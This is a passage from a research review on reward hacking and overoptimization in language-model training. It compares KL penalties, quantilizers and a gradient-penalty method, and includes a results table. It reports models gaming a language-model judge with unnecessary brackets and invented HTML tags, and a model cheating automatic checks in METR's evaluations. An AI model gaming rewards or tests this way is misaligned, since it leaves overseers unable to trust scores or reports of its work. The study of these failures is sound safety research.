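Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments had no KL penalty. When they added one, it worked like stopping training early. The policy ended up closer to the base model, but its true reward was no higher than that of an unpenalized policy at the same distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

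KL divergence is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Best-of-60,000 has a divergence of about 10 from the base model. If the base model does something harmful once in a million answers, best-of-60,000 does it at most 6 percent of the time. A policy that otherwise behaved like the base model could do it 76 percent of the time and have the same divergence.

Heavy-tailed errors make the problem worse, as Kwa and colleagues proved in "Catastrophic Goodhart". Suppose the chance of an error larger than E is 1/E², so errors above a million occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average proxy reward by at least 1,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If a policy produces errors above 100 million once in 10,000 answers, the gain is at least 10,000 and the divergence is about 0.003. The true reward may not rise at all. If the chance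 of an error larger than E instead fell as e^(−E), a gain of 1,000 would require a divergence of about 1,000, and the penalty would work.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) raise a different problem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. The penalty measures distance from a model that predicts trusted people, not from the people themselves. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has little evidence of what they would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. The penalty for those actions is then small. The objection also applies to best-of-n and quantilizers, because they limit each action's probability to a multiple of the probability the base model gives it.

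#### An alternative to staying close

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) drop the KL penalty. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change in the answer loses the reward, and that good behaviour sits on broader peaks. Their method penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes as the network's weights change. This steers training towards the broad peaks, even when they are far from the base model.

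They trained small Qwen 2.5 models in three settings. Two used GSM8K, with the reward coming either from a rule that checks the answer and its format or from another language model acting as judge. The third used AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, with the reward coming from a reward model. The table gives accuracy for GSM8K and, for AlpacaFarm, the percentage of answers that a GPT-4.1 Nano judge preferred to reference answers.

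| Task and model size | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
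| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

The clearest case of gaming is the 1.5B model with a judge. Without a KL penalty, its accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. In the judge experiments, Ackermann and colleagues saw models add unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags that confused the judge, even though it had the correct answer. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, and in every row the model with the penalty ended up better than it started. The theoretical failures of KL penalties evidently don't always occur in practice.

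With the rule-based reward, which was an accurate proxy, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent. The gradient penalty did best in every row, which suggests that an agent doesn't have to stay near the imitator to avoid gaming.

That conclusion is tentative. The researchers searched for the best strength of each penalty, the 1.5B results on GSM8K appear to come from single runs, and no model had more than 3 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the method could encourage gaming if the proxy had a broad peak in the wrong place. A designer would have no warning, because the gradient would be small there. The method also doesn't limit how often the agent does something the base model almost never does, so it offers no equivalent of the bound nk.

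### Current models and the missing comparison

Gaming also affects much larger models. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A run that passes the automatic check by cheating earns the proxy reward, and evaluators who decide whether to count it as a success are deciding whether it also earns the true reward.

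None of the studies above compares an imitator, a reinforcement learner and a true quantilizer on the same language task. Gao and colleagues come closest, but they use best-of-n instead of a quantilizer. Huang and colleagues' cut-off method is more like a quantilizer, but they compare it with best-of-n and the base model, not with reinforcement learning.

The missing test would take fairly little compute. For each question, a program could draw 1,000 answers from the imitator and choose one at random from the 100 with the highest proxy scores. Huang and colleagues had already generated about 20,000 answers per question, which is enough for this test. Best-of-19 would be a natural comparison, since it reaches the same average rank. If the quantilizer had the higher true reward, it would probably be because errors cluster at the very top of the ranking, where best-of-19 chooses more often than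 the quantilizer does. A reinforcement learner stopped at the same average proxy score would complete the comparison.
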